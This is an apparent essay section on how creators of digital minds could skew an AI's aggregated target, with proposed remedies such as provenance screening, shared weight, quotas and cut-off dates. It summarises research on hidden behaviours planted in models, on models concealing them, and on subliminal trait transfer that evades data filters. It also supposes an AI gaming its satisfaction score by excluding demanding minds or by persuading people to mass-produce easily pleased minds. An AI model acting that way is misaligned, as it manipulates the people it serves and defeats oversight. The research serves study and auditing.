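Whoever applies the test can also shift the target, without creating any minds. Suppose 2 billion minds have suspicious origins, and half of them want to settle Mars while half want it left empty. Human officials who favour settlement might honestly find the evidence against their opponents more convincing. If they excluded 60% of the opponents and 40% of the supporters, 600 million supporters and 400 million opponents would remain, giving the officials' side a lead of 200 million.

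They could reduce this bias by choosing the test before they know which minds it will exclude, and by judging cases without knowing which side each mind supports. For example, the AI might tell them that a creator and all his minds agree about Mars, but not whether they want to settle it. Hiding their views would be difficult if the creator was famous or if the reasons for making the minds revealed them.

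Letting the AI decide would not automatically make the decision neutral. If its task is to satisfy the members of the base, it can improve its score by finding that the most demanding minds have suspicious creators. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that honest, objective AI systems could arbitrate factual disputes, which might include disputes about why someone made a mind. They caution that people could struggle to verify that such a system was trustworthy. At a minimum, the system that judges creators' motives should gain nothing from the result, which rules out the AI whose target the result would affect.

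## Screening minds by their origin

An AI could screen minds by their provenance, meaning the evidence of how, when and by whom they were made. A creator's motive may leave no evidence once the creator is dead, but making a digital mind usually leaves traces in the mind itself or in its maker's files. Judges with a stake in the outcome have less room to go wrong when others can check the answer. How, when and by whom a mind was made are separate questions, and they could expose different kinds of tilt.

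| Question | What the answer could reveal |
|---|---|
| Who made the mind? | One person or faction behind much of the new weight, like the valley resident with his 3,000 minds |
| Which earlier mind did it come from? | Near-copies like Dr. Evil's, or minds with varied lives that share one ancestor |
| What training did it have? | Lessons that favoured one side, or a teacher with strong views |
| Which batch did it belong to? | A sudden burst of minds after the rule became known, or a leaning that a whole product line shares by accident |
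| Did someone put a certain preference there on purpose? | An engineered preference such as Cleo's wish for an empty Mars |

Screening by ancestry goes further than merging similar minds, because minds with different memories and temperaments can still descend from one original. Nobody can test digital minds for shared ancestry yet, but researchers have built such tests for language models.

### Tracing one language model to another

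Developers often make a new language model by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether one model was derived from another in this way. In the paper's example, Alice has trained a model and suspects that Bob's model comes from it. Her test works because models memorize text from late in their training slightly better than text from earlier, and fine-tuning rarely erases the difference.

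1. Alice shuffles her texts at random before training and keeps a list of their order.
2. Later, she takes a large random sample of those texts and measures how probable Bob's model finds each one.
3. Some texts are easy for any model to predict, so she corrects each score using the score from a model she knows is unrelated to hers.
4. She ranks the texts by corrected score and by their place in her list, and calculates the correlation between the two rankings.
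5. She works out how often an unrelated model would show a correlation at least that high by luck. This is the p-value.

Because the order was random, an unrelated model could match it only by chance, even if Bob had trained it on the same texts. The correlation is typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so Alice needs a large sample. If the correlation were 0.01, a sample of 10,000 texts would give a p-value of about 0.16, which is weak evidence, but a million texts would give one below 10⁻²².

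Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on more than 40 fine-tuned models and got p-values of around one in a hundred million or lower in all but six cases. They also found strong evidence that the documentation of a widely used research model misstated which version of a dataset its developers had used. But the test requires a record of the order of the training data, and many developers are reluctant to disclose theirs.

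Other tests compare the models' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model's internal units start out random and interchangeable, so two separately trained models are unlikely to develop similar units in the same places. A fine-tuned model mostly keeps its parent's arrangement. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, used this difference to test the 210 pairs among 21 models and identified all 69 that were related. The test worked even on a model whose further training was more than a third as long as its parent's original training.

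Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, built a faster tool that reads only a small sample of each model's parameters. It found the right parent for all 13 models in its main benchmark and made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. But a tool that wrongly matches nearly 3% of unrelated pairs could also make no false matches in a sample of 107. At that rate, one comparison for each of 8 billion minds would produce more than 200 million false matches.

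A tester who can only question a model has less evidence to work with. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave models random openings and counted how often a suspect continued them the same way as a possible parent. They checked whether the two agreed more than the suspect agreed with control models. Across benchmarks with more than 600 models, 90–95% of the matches were correct, and the test found 80–90% of the true descendants. Asking more questions revealed more descendants but also produced more false matches, because the test began to detect similarities between unrelated models. Two separately developed medical models, for example, might give similar answers because they cover the same subject. Kuditipudi and colleagues likewise found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a parent and its descendant.

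*Who Built This Model?* (2026) is the closest work for questions about batches. It uses patterns in the parameters to distinguish models with independent origins from models in the same series and models that share a base.

Tests that compare parameters cannot detect distillation, in which a new model learns from another model's outputs without inheriting its parameters. Zhu and colleagues count the two models as independent. A digital mind could therefore have learned all its opinions from another mind and still appear unrelated to it.

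### Records and proofs of training

To tell identical minds like Cleo and Dora apart, an AI would need a record from the time of their creation. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger of this kind. The trainer converts the list of training documents into a short code that would change if anyone altered the list, and links it to codes for the model's initial parameters and later stages. An auditor can then confirm that nobody has edited the history, but cannot tell from the ledger whether the trainer carried out the training it describes.

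A verifier can check how a model was trained by repeating part of the training. In *OVIG* (2026), the verifier replays selected training steps and compares the results, allowing for the small differences that arise between computers even when nobody cheats. A zero-knowledge proof can instead convince an auditor that a certain procedure produced a model, without revealing the data or the parameters. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites a system that proves each training step in less than a second for a network with 10 million parameters.

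That is fast, but the network is tiny. At one second per step, proving a run of 143,000 steps, the length used for the Pythia research models, would take about 40 hours. If proving time grew in proportion to network size, a 12-billion-parameter model would take more than five years on the same hardware. *OVIG* also describes such proofs as still too resource-intensive for routine training of large models.

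Someone defending a mind may need to prove that something did not happen, for example that its maker gave it no lessons about Mars. Statistical methods can usually show only that a trainer did use certain data, but *Training Witnesses* (2026) presents a method for proving that a trainer did not. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system in which the trainer commits to a dataset and a finished model. Auditors can later request the result of any calculation on them, such as how many documents mention Mars.

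*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) favours making trainers commit to their data and procedure before training begins. A similar rule could cover every digital mind created after it took effect, but it could not supply records for older minds.

### Audits for planted objectives

Auditors can also look for the preference itself. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours and not to admit them when asked directly. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, including opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country or bloc. An investigating AI agent then tried to identify each model's hidden behaviour. Its most effective tools used other models to generate varied prompts for the model under investigation. Success depended heavily on the training method, and behaviours learned from synthetic documents were easier to find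 than those learned from demonstrations.

An audit like this could expose a mind that hides its opposition to settling Mars. It would add little in Cleo's case, since she is open about hers. Finding a preference also does not show that anyone planted it. Sheshadri and colleagues knew the behaviours in their models were deliberate only because they had put them there.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting saved states of a digital mind approve or veto later changes to it. An auditor screening the mind could use the same saved states to find out when a preference appeared, and then check what the mind's maker was doing at the time.

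### Subliminal learning

Inspecting a mind's training data may not reveal the cause of a preference. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that one language model can pass a preference to another through data that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give one model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of cats. They have it do an unrelated task, such as continuing sequences of numbers, and fine-tune a second model, the student, on its answers. Then they ask the student about animals.

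Cloud and colleagues discarded answers in the wrong format, which removed 23–38% of the number data, and trained each student on 10,000 of the rest. The students tended to pick up the teacher's preference for a particular animal, although they had seen only numbers.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with several animals. With the model's standard instructions, the share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in the best case. When the researchers left those instructions out during the test, the share was only 12.9%. The effect also disappeared when they adjusted all the student's parameters instead of training a small add-on. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that adjusting all the parameters typically prevented the effect.

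Where the effect occurs, it can last across generations of models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a teacher was trained to prefer owls. A student was then trained on numbers the teacher generated, the next student on that student's numbers, and so on for ten generations. Each student started as a fresh copy of the same base model. The teacher mentioned owls in every answer, the first generation in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The untreated base model never mentioned them in 300 answers. These figures come from three chains, two of which the researchers chose because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers.

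With the standard instructions removed, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but a measurement of its internal activity still showed a shift toward the teacher. An audit that relied on the model's answers would have missed that shift.

Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student models had to share a base model or behave very similarly for a trait to pass between them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) later reported a consistent result, in which training a Qwen model on numbers from an OLMo model did not make it name the teacher's favourite animal more often.

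Tang, Anand and Paulo showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) that subliminal learning can occur without a shared base model. They compared students trained on numbers from biased teachers with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model. When teacher and student began as the same Pythia model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference than every control, with a median gain among them of 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different architectures, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. Most of the detailed experiments used small models. They also produced the effect while adjusting all of a small model's parameters, so it does not always depend on an add-on.

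Suppose a company trains digital bookkeepers on accounts written by a digital mind that wants Mars left empty. If they share its base model, they might acquire the same wish even though the accounts contain only sums of money. Searching the training data for mentions of Mars would find nothing. The company might not know it had changed the bookkeepers' views, so a test of its motives would find nothing either. However, these experiments mostly involve favourite animals, and do not show that a wish about Mars would pass between minds in this way or survive extrapolation.

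Filters can also miss a hidden bias in ordinary writing. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes experiments in which a bias passed between different families of models through text that researchers had cleared of explicit references to it. Many filters, including some that used language models, could not reliably remove the bias even when it was known. Sometimes there is no text written by a teacher model to inspect. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge model can pass on a trait just by scoring a student model's own answers.

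Auditors have alternatives to reading the data for content. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* shows that simple numerical summaries of text can reveal the topic of a hidden bias. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits from changes in a student's parameters, without using the training data. Lineage tests could also help by finding minds that share a base, since these are more likely to influence one another. Training records would be more useful if they listed which mind produced or scored each piece of data and how that mind was trained. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar measured preferences could pass on those preferences to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents had expressed them.

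### What errors would cost

None of these methods has a known error rate for digital minds, so the following rates are invented. Suppose 2 billion designed minds and 8 billion ordinary digital minds apply to join the base. A test catches 95% of the designed minds and wrongly flags 2% of the ordinary ones.

| | Designed minds | Ordinary minds |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 1.9 billion | 160 million |
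| Admitted | 100 million | 7.84 billion |

The test removes most of the shift caused by designed minds, but it excludes more ordinary minds than it admits designed ones. If the 160 million ordinary minds it wrongly excludes all wanted to settle Mars, and the 100 million designed minds it admits all wanted Mars left empty, the exclusions would change a majority vote more than the admissions would.

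When designed minds are rarer, a larger share of the exclusions are mistakes. If there were only 20 million designed minds among the 8 billion ordinary ones, the test would catch 19 million of them but also exclude 160 million ordinary minds. About 89% of the exclusions would be mistakes.

The AI could give every flagged mind a second test and exclude only those that fail both. If the second test had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, wrongful exclusions in the original example would fall from 160 million to 3.2 million, but the number of designed minds admitted would rise from 100 million to 195 million. Whether the second test is worth adding depends on how easily a minority can block a plan under the AI's rule for combining wishes.

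The mistakes might not be independent, though, because digital minds come in batches. A catch rate of 95% could mean that the test recognises 19 designs out of 20. If a billion designed minds shared the remaining design, all of them would get in. The 160 million wrongly excluded minds might all come from one honest maker, in which case an entire community would be excluded.

### Common ancestors and missing records

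Even a test that identified ancestry perfectly could lead an AI to exclude the wrong minds. A million minds might share a base because it was cheap and reliable, yet disagree about Mars as much as humans do, and humans have common ancestors too. To establish a tilt, an AI would also need evidence that the shared origin had changed the minds' wishes about the matter in question, for example from comparing them with similar minds built on a different base. It would need further evidence to prove that someone intended the change.

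Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related AI systems might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively, such as rights in shared intellectual property. If records of these relationships could also be used to take away minds' weight in the aggregate, makers and minds would have less reason to keep them. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that an AI might violate someone's privacy merely by inferring their inner thoughts from public behaviour. Examining a mind's parameters to find the source of its opinions is more intrusive, and a mind that has done nothing suspicious has good reason to object.

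Many innocent minds may have no records. More than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, have no documented parentage, according to a survey that Bin Adil and Aamir cite. They consider a false accusation the worst mistake their tool can make, so it never treats a missing record as evidence against a model. An AI that followed this rule would admit some designed minds whose origins it could not trace. But a mind cannot document its own creation after the fact, and excluding it for missing records would penalise it for its maker's carelessness. Makers should be responsible for keeping records and could face penalties if they don't. Undocumented minds would keep their weight unless other evidence counted against them.

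## Rules that limit creators' influence without judging the minds

Giving undocumented minds the benefit of the doubt protects the innocent ones, but it also rewards creators who hide their work. An AI could make hiding pointless by following rules that deny creators any gain, regardless of what the minds want or why the creators made them. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think such rules are needed in ordinary elections, because a rich enough creator could otherwise buy an election by making AI voters.

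### Sharing the creator's weight

Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion that people might have to share a vote with their copies could extend to all digital minds. In one version, each person receives one share of weight at birth, and creating digital minds never adds to the total. Identical twins each get a share. A person who uploads their brain and survives divides one share with the upload, and anyone who makes new minds divides a share with them.

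Suppose 10 million of the world's 8 billion people each make 200 minds, for a total of 2 billion. If every mind counted in full, the creators and their minds would together have 20% of all the weight. If each creator instead splits one share equally with their minds, each of them gets 1/201 of a share, and the group keeps its original 0.125% without anyone having to examine what the minds want.

The rule also works well for minds that are hard to count. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, point out that "one person, one vote" assumes separate, countable people, whereas an AI system might split into many duplicates and later merge them. They doubt there is a clear answer to how many persons such a system contains. Under the rule, if a mind with 0.005 of a share splits into a hundred duplicates, they still have 0.005 between them, so their number matters only if they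 disagree.

The AI does need to know who made each mind. If it gave full weight to minds of unknown origin, creators who hid the origin of 5% of the 2 billion would gain 100 million shares, ten times what they had before. As a compromise between full weight and none, minds of unknown origin could divide a fixed pool, such as 1% of the total weight. Adding more of them would then take weight only from others in the pool.

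Some creators, such as companies, have no weight to share with the minds they make. A company is a legal person but not a member of the base, and *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that extending the vote to such fictional persons could give several votes to the people in charge of corporations. Minds made by a company would therefore inherit no weight from it. The AI could instead divide the owners' weight between the owners and the minds. But if a firm with 2 million shareholders makes 500 million minds, each shareholder would keep only about 0.004 of their original weight, including people who own stock only through a pension and had no say in the decision. If the weight came only from the ten directors who approved the order, the other shareholders would keep theirs, but the minds would get almost none.

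The AI that serves the target also has no share. If the minds it makes have no weight, it gains nothing by pleasing them. But it could persuade humans to create them instead. In the earlier satisfaction example, the AI raised the average from 0.7 to 0.92 by making 80 billion easily pleased minds. If every human agreed to make ten of these minds, each human and each mind would have one-eleventh of a share, and the weighted average would again be 0.92. Sharing weight prevents one group from gaining at another's expense, but it has no effect when everyone creates minds at the same rate.

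Creators who don't mind losing weight in the target are harmless by themselves, because their minds get only the weight they give up. But a faction could buy that weight. Suppose it finds people who have no interest in Mars and pays each of them to become the official creator of 99 minds like Cleo. Each creator would then pass 99% of their share to those minds. In the model of a race between factions, one person's share was worth $125,000 to a faction, so it could make tempting offers. Officials could ban these sales, as they ban the sale of votes, but they would then have to inquire into motives again to decide whether each creator really wanted the minds.

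Shared weight fails entirely under some rules for combining wishes. If the AI rescales every mind's utilities to the same variance, a single mind that wants exactly one outcome, like Cederborg's Bob, can outvote all humans when there are enough possible outcomes. Halving that mind's weight only raises the number required from about 2.6 × 10²⁰ to about 10²¹.

The minds themselves bear most of the unfairness. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe Emma, an AI system with a mind much like an adult human's. She lives under the same kinds of laws and social rules as everyone else, but she cannot vote, own property or enter contracts of her own accord. Her makers also prevent her from developing political views because they fear annoying customers. Bradley and Saad call this wrongful disenfranchisement. A mind with 0.005 of a share is only slightly better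 off than Emma, though it did nothing to cause this, and its descendants do worse. If every mind makes two more and all of them survive, each has 1/59,049 of the original share after ten generations, while every human child born in that time receives a whole share.

A defender of the rule could grant a digital mind a new share if making it was as slow, expensive and unpredictable as raising a human child. A digital child whose parents spent eighteen years raising it could then get a full share, while a mind with the same abilities and interests would get almost none if its maker had finished it in an afternoon.

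### A ceiling on digital minds' total weight

Goldstein and Salib consider excluding AI systems designed to do what a particular person wants, since their votes would duplicate that person's. This exclusion would not apply to Cleo, because her wish is her own. For AI systems with private preferences, Goldstein and Salib suggest, among other options, limiting their combined vote to some fraction of the total.

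The right share of the weight for digital minds depends on how much agreement the AI requires. Suppose 95% of humans support settling Mars, all digital minds oppose it, and the AI requires 90% agreement. If digital minds have 5% of the weight, overall support is 90.25% and the plan goes ahead. If they have 10%, support falls to 85.5% and they can block it.

A ceiling on digital minds' combined influence requires a way to tell them from humans, but no record of who made each one. But it leaves each digital mind with less influence as their number grows. With 8 billion humans, 800 billion digital minds and a ceiling of 5%, each human has the influence of 1,900 digital minds. People who upload themselves would lose nearly all their influence, even if their values didn't change.

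Creators would also keep competing for the weight under the ceiling. A faction could fill most of the 5% with its own minds, taking weight from digital minds that companies and parents had made for other reasons, but not from humans.

### Permits, quotas and bonds

Limits on creation avoid some of this unfairness, because a mind that was never made has no vote to lose. Shulman and Bostrom suggest two such limits for an imagined society where anyone can make a baby from garden waste every few minutes. Prospective parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or officials might issue a limited number of permits.

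Either limit would restrict reproductive liberty, which most societies value highly. Bostrom and Shulman reply that some familiar rights will need to be adapted for beings with superhuman capabilities, much as campaign finance laws may restrict the speech of billionaires and corporations. The comparison fits creators especially well, because limits on creating minds and campaign finance laws both restrict how much political influence money can buy.

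A bond could considerably reduce the number of minds a faction can make. With $1 trillion, it could make a billion minds at $1,000 each, but only about 10 million if each also required a $100,000 bond. But a bond that covers only a mind's needs might be far smaller. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to need much less income than humans to live equally well, and a creator could design minds that need hardly anything. The bond would then be lowest for the minds that are cheapest to mass-produce. A bond large enough to deter factions would have to exceed what the minds need, and would make digital parenthood unaffordable for most people.

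Quotas treat rich and poor creators more equally. Suppose each of 8 billion people may make one digital mind, which counts in full. If a faction of 100 million people uses all its permits and only a tenth of everyone else does, the faction's share of the weight rises from 1.25% to about 2.25%. Better organisation helps the faction, but it can at most roughly double its weight. This limit holds only if permits can't be sold, since a rich faction could otherwise buy them from people who don't want to make a digital mind.

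Goldstein and Salib also mention requiring randomised ideological variation whenever AI systems reproduce. If a creator had to draw 2 billion minds' opinions at random from a human population split 60 to 40 on Mars, the new minds would split almost exactly 60 to 40. Chance would typically change the margin by only about 44,000 votes. Each mind could have full weight, which makes this option kinder to the minds than sharing. But officials would have to check how creators chose the opinions. A creator might also give the minds varied opinions about Mars but the same hidden disposition, which would lead them all to one conclusion after a thousand years of reflection.

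A ban is the strictest quota. *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* favours preventing the creation of digital minds only while certain conditions hold, rather than forever. For an idealized-value target, the ban could last until the AI finishes its first count. A temporary ban would delay people who want to have digital children or be uploaded, and some of them might die waiting. A permanent ban would also prevent all the good lives that digital minds might have.

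*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests minimal standards for the kinds of minds that people may create. Such standards could prevent miserable lives, but they would do little to stop creators from tilting the target, because Cleo is content and would meet them.

### A closed base and its cut-off date

A closed base counts only minds that existed by a cut-off date, so creators gain nothing by making more minds after it. To apply this rule, the AI needs to know only when each mind came into existence. According to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, a dozen US states have considered a cruder rule since 2022, in bills that would deny legal personhood to AI systems in advance.

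If officials announce the cutoff date in advance, every faction can rush to create minds before it. Suppose creators who oppose settling Mars can make 10 million minds a day. With 30 days' notice they can make 300 million, and with 160 days' notice they can make 1.6 billion, enough to cancel average human support of +0.2. People who had planned a digital child for the following year would hurry too. Officials would also have to define carefully when a mind counts as existing, or Dr. Evil could store a trillion files the night before and claim that all of them had met the deadline.

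A secret date prevents a rush only if nobody leaks it. The officials who chose it could warn their friends, or look at the population figures afterwards and pick whichever month suited their side. If they published an encrypted record of the date in advance, they could later prove that they had not changed it, but not that they had kept it secret. Even if the officials were honest, a faction that lost narrowly would have good reason to suspect them, which would work against CEV's aim of giving people no reason to fight.

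Officials could instead announce a public lottery one year in advance, then draw the date at random from the ten years before the draw. A mind made just after the announcement would have only about a 10% chance of counting. In the race model, a faction would then start building only if a mind cost less than $12,500, rather than $125,000. Nobody could leak the date, because nobody would know it before the draw. But the lottery could also exclude minds made years before anyone had heard of the rule.

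An objection raised in the discussion of Wei Dai's story about Dr. Evil applies to any cut-off date. If the AI counts the population of the year 2000, before anyone could make digital copies, it favours groups that grew fast between 1900 and 2000, so perhaps it should use the population of 1900. But that favours groups that grew fast before 1900, and there is no obvious place to stop. If those earlier gains are legitimate, it is hard to explain why Dr. Evil's are not.

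The valley could face the same difficulty without any digital minds. Suppose its 10,000 residents live in two villages, one with 6,000 people who want the river left alone and the other with 4,000 who want the dam. A century ago, each village had 2,000 people. A cut-off date today gives the first village a majority, but a cut-off a century ago would give the villages equal weight. People in the second village could complain that they are losing only because their neighbours had larger families.

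Arbital's reason for leaving out the dead is that they are not here to object. Digital minds made after the cutoff date could object, so this reason supports admitting them.

A better answer is that the date is meant to remove a motive for creating minds. This doesn't depend on earlier gains being more legitimate. Nobody had children in 1900 to shift an AI's target, and moving the date back past the point where people could both foresee the rule and mass-produce minds would change who benefits without deterring anyone. The regress therefore has a reasonable stopping place, though people could dispute the exact year. This answer cannot justify the result to Dora, whose random design served no political plan but who loses her say because other people might have abused the same technology.

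Human children born after the cutoff date would also be outside the base. Most would have living parents whose extrapolated wishes protected them, but many digital minds would have no such parents. An exception for human births would make the rule more popular, but the AI would then exclude minds for being digital as well as for being created after the cutoff.

### Minds made illegally

Some creators will make minds without a permit or after a cut-off date. Bostrom and Shulman's compromise for illegally mass-produced copies gives them equal moral status but less political power, and an AI could extend it to any unlicensed mind. The AI would only need to check a register of permits, not the creator's motives for breaking the law.

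The minds could still have strong legal protection. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a case for giving digital people rights against interference, such as the right to hold property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. It also warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. A right not to be deleted carries little of that risk, but property rights carry more because 20 billion minds with wages could buy hardware and influence.

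The compromise is easier to defend when there are few such minds. If one resident illegally makes 3,000 minds, those minds are less than a quarter of the valley's population. If factions illegally make 20 billion, most of the people in the world have almost no say in its future. Bostrom and Shulman hold that the most important purpose of non-discrimination principles is to stop digital minds from becoming "an abused subordinate caste". They allow limits that make a broadly acceptable society possible, but a society most of its members never accepted would not fit that description well.

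They also suggest that AI systems may deserve compensation for restrictions that protect public safety, and that this could come once the danger has passed. Society could even save copies of early systems to benefit them later. An unlicensed mind whose weight was removed to deter other creators has a similar claim. It could receive a secure income, extra computing time or a guaranteed place to live. None of these would restore its influence, but they would make those who benefit from the rule bear part of its burden.

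Later admission to the base would come closer to repairing the loss. Moret's rule would admit the minds as soon as they existed. With a closed base, they would have to wait until the existing members' extrapolated wishes favoured admitting them, which should happen, according to Arbital, if inclusion really is right. Forecasts of public opinion give limited support for that hope. Caviola and Saad's respondents gave a median forecast that, ten years after the first digital mind, 60% of citizens would believe such minds exist. They expected 50% to support basic protection from harm and 30% to support civil rights beyond that. Extrapolation might raise these figures, but to admit the minds, existing members would have to vote to reduce their own weight.

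Admission might also come too late. If humans settle Mars while Cleo waits, a vote afterwards cannot give her an untouched planet.

Creators who expect the base to relent have a reason to make minds anyway. In the race model, a 20% chance of eventual admission at full weight would make minds worth building at any cost below $25,000. The base could reduce this incentive by admitting unlicensed minds with a share of their creator's weight, or by giving them full weight only on questions that arose after their creation. Under the second rule, creators would find it hard to know which preferences to engineer. The minds would have full weight on a new question about how to treat digital minds, but not on the old question about Mars.

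### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Incentive removed | Unfairness caused | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weight | Gaining weight by making minds, unless creators can buy other people's shares | Minds with many siblings have almost no say | Who made each mind |
| Ceiling on digital minds | Overwhelming humans by numbers, but not competing with other digital minds | Each digital mind counts for less as the population grows | Which minds are digital |
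| Bonds | Making large numbers of minds with borrowed or limited money | Favours rich creators | Who made each mind and what it needs |
| Non-transferable quotas | Gaining much more than one extra vote per person | Limits people who want several digital children | Every act of creation, including secret ones |
| Closed base, announced date | Making minds after the date, but not before | Excludes everyone who comes later | When each mind came into existence |
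| Closed base, date drawn by lottery | Most of the gain from a last-minute rush | Also excludes some older minds by chance | When each mind came into existence |
| Less power for unlicensed minds | Breaking the law to gain weight, unless creators expect an amnesty | Minds pay for their creators' crimes | Which minds have permits |

How much the unfairness matters depends on what the minds are like. Goldstein and Salib think the best rule depends partly on whether AI systems have wellbeing that matters morally. Even if they don't, the strictest rule might still wrong some of them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a system with a sense of justice and its own conception of a good life could be a person even if it felt nothing. They add that the complications this would cause are no reason to deny it, although such a system might not need the same rights as a human.

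Quotas strike the best balance while officials can still enforce them, because they prevent most of the tilt and leave permitted minds with full weight. Shared weight is a good backup for minds made without permits, because the creator gains nothing from them and the minds keep at least a small say. A closed base needs the least information, so it suits a world where officials have lost track of who is making minds, but it is the hardest on minds like Dora.

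The people these rules restrain may be able to vote them away, so Goldstein and Salib expect that many such rules would need constitutional protection from ordinary majorities. They argue that all parties should prefer this protection when gaming the vote is costly, has an uncertain outcome and could destroy the benefits that everyone shares. A faction with a billion minds ready to run is no longer uncertain about the outcome, so the parties should agree on a rule before anyone has built those minds.
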